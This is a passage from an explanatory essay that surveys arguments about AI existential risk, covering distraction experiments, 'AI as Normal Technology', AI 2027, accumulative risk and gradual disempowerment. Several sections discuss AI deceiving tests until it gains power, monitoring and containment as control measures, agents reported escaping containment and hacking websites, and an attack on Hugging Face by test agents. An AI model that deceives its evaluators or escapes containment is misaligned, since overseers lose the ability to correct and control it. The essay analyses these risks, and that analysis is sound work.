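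*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the claim into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the extra hype draws effort away from present harms. The first step is doubtful because the investment has a simpler explanation. ChatGPT's success attracted it, and the rush that followed made people worry about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested a different version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes readers worry less about everything else. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had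 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in each experiment read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

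The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. With 69 hypotheses, three or four would pass that test by chance, so the authors adjusted the p-values upwards.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
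|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
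| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Any effect they had on worry about immediate harm was mostly to increase it. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

There was some sign of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

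The experiments also measured something narrower than the critics' complaint, which is about years of coverage. Participants answered right after reading a few headlines. They could also rate every harm as a serious concern, whereas a minister with limited time or a foundation with limited money has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

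### Research money and lawmakers' time

There is some evidence about lawmakers' attention. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums, and Bender and Hanna complain that one was devoted entirely to existential risk. Hanna recalls that Schumer asked the participants for their p(doom). Sanders said at the 2026 panel that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. Both can be right, since one forum in nine is a real share of a senator's time but far short of legislation. We can't tell from the count what Schumer would have put in that forum's place.

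In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said that catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out. Its warning is some evidence that it thought policymakers could be distracted, but does not show that any bill on present harms failed because they were.

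Opposition to regulation looks like a stronger obstacle in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have blocked rules against both present and future harms. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan used the critics' word, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and that another adviser, David Sacks, declared the doomers wrong. Both belong to a camp that fears too much regulation, so they are not asking lawmakers to spend the time on data workers instead.

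The evidence about research money is thinner. Maréchal said on the podcast that effective altruists, many of whom give priority to existential risk, are pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. She gave no figures. Governments also spend substantial sums on preventing catastrophe, as Canada and Germany have done through Bengio's LawZero. That money would count as distraction only if some of it would otherwise have paid for work on present harms, and it might just as well have come from an industrial budget. A good test would be to track the same funders over several years and check whether their grants for work on bias, labour or privacy fell as their grants for work on catastrophe grew.

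### Whether one worry leaves room for the other

People who fear catastrophe reply that concern is not a fixed quantity. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the Zurich experiments and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is stronger than the experiments support. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

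The reply is more convincing where one rule would address both kinds of harm. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose how they build their models and to answer for the results. Bengio wants them to show independent experts that a system is safe. Either demand would put the burden of proof on the developer, and an inspector with access to a model could look for both bias and hidden aims. There may also be a tactical reason to raise both kinds of harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

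Other remedies address only one side's concerns. Higher pay for data workers would not stop an agent from escaping, and better security at OpenAI would not help a translator. Somebody has to set priorities among these remedies, and the critics do not trust the other side to do so fairly. In *The AI Con* (2025), as quoted in Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna write that people who care about humanity's future should be working to decarbonise. Instead they see a rush towards larger models that use more energy. This is a fair charge against companies that warn of extinction while building data centres, but it does not apply to campaigners who want the building to slow down.

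Sanders's case shows how hard it is to tell whether worry about extinction has displaced worry about present harms. Hanna complained that he mentioned labour and data centres only in asides before returning to extinction. A few weeks earlier, he had held a press conference about AI with leaders of the nurses', teachers' and auto workers' unions. Maréchal attended and thought it was excellent, apart from a few remarks about doom.

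Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who campaigns on privacy, has an argument for addressing present harms that does not depend on whether concern about later dangers distracts from them. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes an interview in which she says that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argues that waiting for a danger that includes the most privileged person in the world implies that the harms to these groups do not matter until then. This is a strong reason to act on present harms now, whatever the Zurich experiments found. It does not show that the later danger is small, and if that danger came, the people Whittaker lists would face it too.

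## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share many of the critics' worries about present harms, but they also predict that people can stay in charge of far more capable AI. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because each transformed society over decades while people and institutions adapted.

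### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, laws and habits to change. A laboratory can improve a method suddenly, but diffusion usually takes decades.

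Proponents of this view use electric power as their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant someone had spotted the problem. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was safe because losing a game hurts no one. Self-driving cars, whose mistakes can injure people, took over two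 decades to develop.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from its use rather than its development. Harm therefore need not increase suddenly when a laboratory makes a breakthrough, and people have time to respond. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

### Why ability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But they say humans would lose control of AI only if greater capability gave a system power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and the system then used that power against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable system will gain power, so they try to align its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping it from gaining power.

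"AI as Normal Technology" points out that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. It regards AI as another such tool. It therefore compares AI with a person who uses AI, and expects the machine alone to do much better at only a few real-world tasks. It makes two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which a chatbot persuades people to donate to charity does not test the second prediction, because people often give willingly.

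"AI as Normal Technology" proposes limiting a system's power with methods from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. The paper opposes having a person approve every action, because that person would soon approve them without checking.

A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that its owners would have noticed the problem much earlier. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

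This works against a clumsy system, but a system that could recognise a test might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deception "a mere engineering problem", and note that AI also helps people detect deception and that developers can examine a model's internal workings. They concede that how useful such examination is depends on the system's design and on investment in the research. This is the weakest part of their argument, because it assumes that detection will keep up with deception.

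### Resilience and the risks they take seriously

Narayanan and Kapoor take accidents, misuse and companies cutting safety to compete seriously, but they argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks are large harms short of catastrophe: entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in some occupations, inequality, surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They compare these harms to the harsh working conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. They expect people and companies to cause them by using AI to pursue their own interests. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study.

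"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. A 10% estimate of nuclear war within a decade is different because the uncertainty is mostly about events that have not happened yet, so more observation would not remove it.

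The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that a speculative risk deserves little preparation. Astronomers tracked the asteroid YR4 because it might have hit Earth, and they could use telescopes to find out whether it would. No comparable instrument exists for finding out what a future AI will aim to do. Narayanan and Kapoor support more research on the question, and they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past cases and no precise model to calculate it from.

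They therefore prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. The opposite approach is nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They illustrate the difference with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

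They also argue that nonproliferation would leave a few companies in control and create a single point of failure, because society would be unprepared if a model were stolen or leaked. Some of the measures they prefer carry the opposite risk. Releasing models openly, for example, spreads power and helps defenders, but they admit it might make a superintelligence harder to control. Their argument against drastic measures leaves room for ordinary regulation. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that the argument does not apply to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, job losses or environmental damage.

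### Yann LeCun's different reason for calm

Yann LeCun, who puts p(doom) at effectively zero, argues that language models lack abilities a dangerous AI would need. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that making these models larger would not produce human-level intelligence. In his view, they lack common sense and plan poorly because they learn from text and have no direct experience of the world it describes. In 2024 he wrote that researchers need at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently worries about controlling machines much smarter than people. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues a different design.

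That design centres on a "world model", a component that predicts what would happen if the system took a given action. LeCun would also build in basic drives that training cannot change. He therefore expects that people will eventually build human-level machines and be able to make them safe by design.

LeCun's argument is about what a language model can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is about what society lets a capable system do. A language model that learned to plan well in the physical world would undermine LeCun's argument but not theirs. If companies quickly gave weak, unreliable systems control of power grids, that would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but not LeCun's.

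Computer scientist Cal Newport makes a related argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), which he wrote in September, right after Anthropic employees had warned of extinction. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough, and that companies avoid this problem by claiming their models will work out how to improve themselves.

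### The "AI 2027" authors and other critics

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, also appeared in April 2025. It describes AI agents that outdo people at virtually every task within two years, and an arms race between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that governments can give speculative risks lower priority.

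The two camps disagree most about what limits progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the main limit is the AI's own ability, so they expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI does all AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits are outside the laboratory, in slow experiments, missing data and cautious customers. Kokotajlo and colleagues also consider alignment essential because they expect monitoring and restricted access to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

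Other critics dispute the comparison with older technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't imply AI is normal. The objection is logically sound, since a slow start doesn't rule out sudden change later. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

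Critics also ask what evidence would count against the view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the view can look "almost tautological". According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26.

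The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is impatient with sceptics who keep changing such tests. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named two warning signs: AI agents that escape containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI that solves major mathematical problems. Both have now happened. His complaint applies better to people who once said they would panic at these events than to Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said such abilities were out of reach.

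### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. They wrote up the result with Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought the group together and wrote the first draft. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November, lists eleven points of agreement.

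Most importantly, both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that AI would not be normal if people built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, but they disagree about when it will come. In late 2025 the middle estimates of the three *AI 2027* authors were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon, because they think a system could become that capable only by learning from use in the real world.

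The two sides also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should face independent audits, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

Some of their shared forecasts have held up better than others. The Asterisk piece predicted that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods, and that in early 2029 it would still be unable to discover new science independently. Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for not releasing the code or the instructions, but accepted that the claim added to growing evidence that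 agents can do certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The forecast about science came into doubt in October.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, followed on 20 November. Lin (2026) writes in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that the machines behind these results now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived.

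These results undercut Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability. The two expected AI to far outperform people at few real-world tasks, with chess as the main example, but research mathematics now looks like another. If mathematics counts as science, both camps' forecast for 2029 proved wrong within a year.

The results also conflict with Narayanan's (2026) keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great human discoveries, apart perhaps from a few cases in narrow fields. By October, Aaronson (2026) was writing in *The Mathocalypse* of the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers. Narayanan had said that his explanations for the models' shortfall were hypotheses that needed testing. He had also said that AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, and proofs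 are a prime example.

Mathematics is weaker evidence about adoption. A mathematician can test a proof without building a factory or recruiting patients, so the usual delays do not apply. In the keynote, Narayanan contrasts this with medicine, where clinical trials can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and a better model does not remove the need for them. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas.

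LeCun would find it harder to explain how language models solved hundreds of open problems, because that takes long chains of reasoning, which he thought they were badly suited to. He could still answer that a proof checker pinpoints a model's errors, and that no such checker exists for the physical world.

### Coding and the automation of AI research

AI now writes most of the code at many software companies, so Narayanan and Kapoor treat programming as an early test of their theory. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product the team can take responsibility for. AI has mostly sped up writing the code. A study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

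They also cite employment figures. Companies in New York State must say in notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, one company had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies fill in the forms themselves, so this could be an undercount. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

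Reliability has also lagged behind accuracy, which supports the claim that a capable model is not yet a dependable product. In the keynote, Narayanan reports that agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time is safe to leave unsupervised only if it does the same 70% of tasks perfectly every time, rather than failing unpredictably at any of them.

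The evidence from ordinary software firms may not apply to AI laboratories, however. A laboratory can use its new model the day it is finished, without waiting for a customer or a regulator. If automated research led to much better models, the laboratory could use them for further research without the delay that protects hospitals. Narayanan addressed this in a September note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its own work AI does. He expects that even when AI can do every well-defined task, people will still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and that this will keep them in control. But he thinks that control could break down if AI improved itself with no people involved. He says regulating that kind of self-improvement would be better than limiting computing power.

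Narayanan now says that the normal-technology framework holds only until some break such as self-improvement. This is a significant concession, because in the 2025 essay he and Kapoor had said that the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects. He still thinks that a self-improving system would not automatically become a superintelligence, because much of what it needed to learn would require slow experiments in the outside world. But he and the people he disagrees with are now closer to agreeing on what to watch for.

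### Hacking and the attacker who need not wait

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited software flaws at a rate not seen before. Narayanan and Kapoor responded the next month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They say that attackers don't face the slow adoption process that holds back companies. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

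Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that automated tools for finding security flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. Experts disagree about whether this is still true. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) argues that the model favours attackers, while Ahmad (2026), in *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat*, argues that it does not fundamentally change cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

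They still prefer resilience, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions provide only a short delay. They say governments should use that delay to help weakly defended organisations find and fix their flaws. But they also say that the US federal government, on which this defence depends, is not known for this kind of coordinated work, and that federal action has been slow even on measures that both camps support.

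The attack on Hugging Face in July is harder to fit into the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor expected harm to come mainly from AI that people were using because they had come to trust it in less important work. The agents in this attack were still being tested by OpenAI, and nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to adopt them, so slow adoption gave the company no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on limiting access still applies, since a properly sealed test environment would have prevented the attack.

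## The view that small harms can add up to large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring inequality, surveillance and a weaker press, and they class these as large harms short of catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks such harms could cause a catastrophe if enough built up. She co-wrote DeepMind's 2021 list of risks from language models, which left out superintelligence, and she now argues that a catastrophe would not require superintelligence.

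### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that wear down a society's institutions until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may alter the climate irreversibly.

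Damage also spreads differently on the two routes. A superintelligence could reach almost every part of society, and nothing would hold it back. Ordinary AI systems each damage one part, such as the job market or an election, and the damage then spreads to other parts through existing connections, much as one failed power station can bring down a grid. Each round of damage leaves society less able to recover from the next.

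Some definitions of existential catastrophe exclude a collapse caused by small harms adding up. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the term for one decisive moment and excludes a series of events that is only "bad in sum". Bostrom's definition would include such a collapse if it were global and permanent.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with a thought experiment set in 2040, when nearly everyone relies on AI assistants and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and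 companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income.

Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading has already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

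Evidence supports some parts of this story. Kasirzadeh cites qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe on how surveillance leads people to censor themselves, and work on how local failures spread through connected networks. But the figures for 2040 are invented, and she gives no probability that the parts would combine in this way. The trigger is also odd, because her theory is that a modest shock could destroy a weakened society, and a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one.

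Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage spreads fast, but not that it would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

### Harm that nobody intends

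Critch and Russell explain how societal-scale harm from AI could arise without anyone intending it. They sort such harm into six types by asking in turn whether one group is accountable for creating the AI, whether that group expected a large impact, whether it foresaw harm, and whether it meant to cause harm.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable | Trading programs from many firms crash a market |
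| Bigger than expected | A minor product has a major impact | Hate speech written to test a filter leaks online |
| Worse than expected | A product meant to help does harm | An email assistant teaches people to distrust each other |
| Wilful indifference | Creators foresee harm and carry on | A company keeps a profitable system that harms its users |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals intend harm | Terrorism |
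| State weaponisation | A government intends harm | War |

In one imagined case, an email assistant causes harm that nobody intended. It suggests replies, explains them, and learns from which ones people send. People send more suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone, so the assistant gives more such warnings. Years pass before anyone notices that a large part of the population has become anxious and easily offended.

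In Critch and Russell's most extreme story, the "production web", companies hand management over to software because those that keep human managers fall behind their rivals. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other. Products get cheaper and life improves almost everywhere. Eventually the firms no longer need human customers or workers, and they use up farmland and drinking water. By then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down safely. Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate.

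The taxonomy classifies harms by who is accountable for them, so a harm's category is little guide to its severity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the accountability-based taxonomy does not explicitly consider the killing of everyone.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turn the production web into a general theory. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because these systems need people to run. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms produce coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI did the work, income would by default no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less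 reason to make what people want.

States depend on people in a similar way. They need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. This gives governments a reason to educate people and listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated police would have much less reason to do either. In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea.

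People could lose their influence even if no AI plotted against them and each system did exactly what its owner asked. That makes gradual disempowerment different from loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people might keep their votes and formal authority long after these had stopped affecting much. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from an absolute form, in which they can no longer secure food, land or energy. They consider even the relative form an enormous loss.

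They expect people to notice the harm and still fail to stop it, because each remedy moves the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, the payments would replace lost wages. But citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

The best real-world evidence comes from "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments are less accountable to their citizens. This only partly supports one step of the theory. Even oil states need human police and officials, so we can't learn from them what happens when a government needs nobody. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the government's dependence on its citizens, even though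 that dependence helped create them.

Researchers who worry about AI takeover have doubts too. The AI Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages but calls the argument for economic disempowerment "unconvincing as stated". It treats disempowerment without power-seeking AI as a separate idea that may be plausible. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post in which Kulveit shared the paper, asked whether a peaceful loss of power might be good. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since aristocrats did not lose access to food.

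*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also includes gradual loss of control as a category. It concludes that much of the work of managing it would come after development, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

### From false content to a failed emergency response

Critch and Russell call misinformation a risk factor for humanity's ability to function as a healthy civilisation. Kasirzadeh's scenario suggests how this harm could happen. Suppose a blackout stops a city's water treatment and officials tell residents to boil their water. If residents have seen years of convincing fakes, they may dismiss the warning as another fake, and many could fall ill.

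The first claim, that AI makes convincing false content cheap to produce, is well supported. Criminals already use cloned voices to defraud families, and Kasirzadeh notes that no method reliably detects every fake.

The second link is that easily made content reaches and misleads large numbers of people. This has partial support at best, because a fake that takes no effort to make may still reach no one, and whether AI persuades people is a separate question with its own evidence.

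The third link, from believing some fakes to distrusting all evidence, is conjecture. Kasirzadeh describes it happening in 2040 but does not show that it is happening now. People might respond to fakes by relying more on a few sources they trust. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have slowly learned to spot spam and crude propaganda bots, though they fear that AI will produce new tricks faster than people can learn to recognise them.

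The last link, from distrust to a failed response, is also conjecture. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that plans for governing AI assume a society that can still think and function well enough to carry them out. Its author calls it a synthesis rather than original empirical research. The link is more plausible when a response needs the public's cooperation, as a vaccination campaign does, than when engineers can do the work without it, as in repairing a power line.

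If each of the last three links independently had an even chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about one time in eight. Kasirzadeh could fairly reply that her argument does not depend on any single chain, because many could start from the same weakened institutions and a society might have to break every chain.

### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published the most detailed critique of these gradual scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička argues that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues account for the resistance that disruptive technology usually provokes. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals,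 who may be better at organising.

Jedlička also objects that the scenarios treat the world as one place. The European Union has stronger worker protections, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States regulates lightly. People in these places would probably not lose power at the same speed or in the same way, which makes a "global and permanent" loss less likely.

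A "technological singularity" is a supposed threshold beyond which AI transforms everything. Jedlička ends the critique by proposing the idea of a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of that threshold provokes a reaction strong enough to change the course of AI. For example, widespread fear of superintelligence might prevent anyone from building it. Expectations also affect the outcome in a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

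Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues seem to have published a direct reply, but their papers already answer part of the critique. Jedlička's claim that the papers include only feedback that makes matters worse is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries, and discusses the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolt, but argue that automated surveillance could stop one before it began.

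Jedlička's examples are also less reassuring than they seem. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a government might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any unrest. A violent backlash could itself be the shock that Kasirzadeh fears. Jedlička's critique is therefore more convincing against predictions of a smooth decline than against predictions of a disastrous one.

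### Proposals to drop "near-term" and "long-term"

If present harms can lead to a catastrophe, it makes little sense for separate groups of researchers to study the two. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called this divide a mistake before chatbots made it widely known. They argued that researchers worried about the distant future should care about the present, because today's policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes. Those working on present problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

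Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, proposed replacing the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four scales for how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A biased hiring program uses present technology, but it could entrench inequality for generations, so neither label fits it.

The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that such AI was not a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

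Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined what safety researchers study. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. They sorted these into eight groups, the largest of which dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a corrupted image that an AI system misclassifies. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

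"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that equating it with work on existential risk has drawbacks. Doing so may put off researchers with other concerns, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

The review shows that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it cannot fairly measure the proportion. Its search terms included "robust", which brought in papers on noisy data. It also left out most preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, as the authors acknowledge. The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

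### What each side would lose

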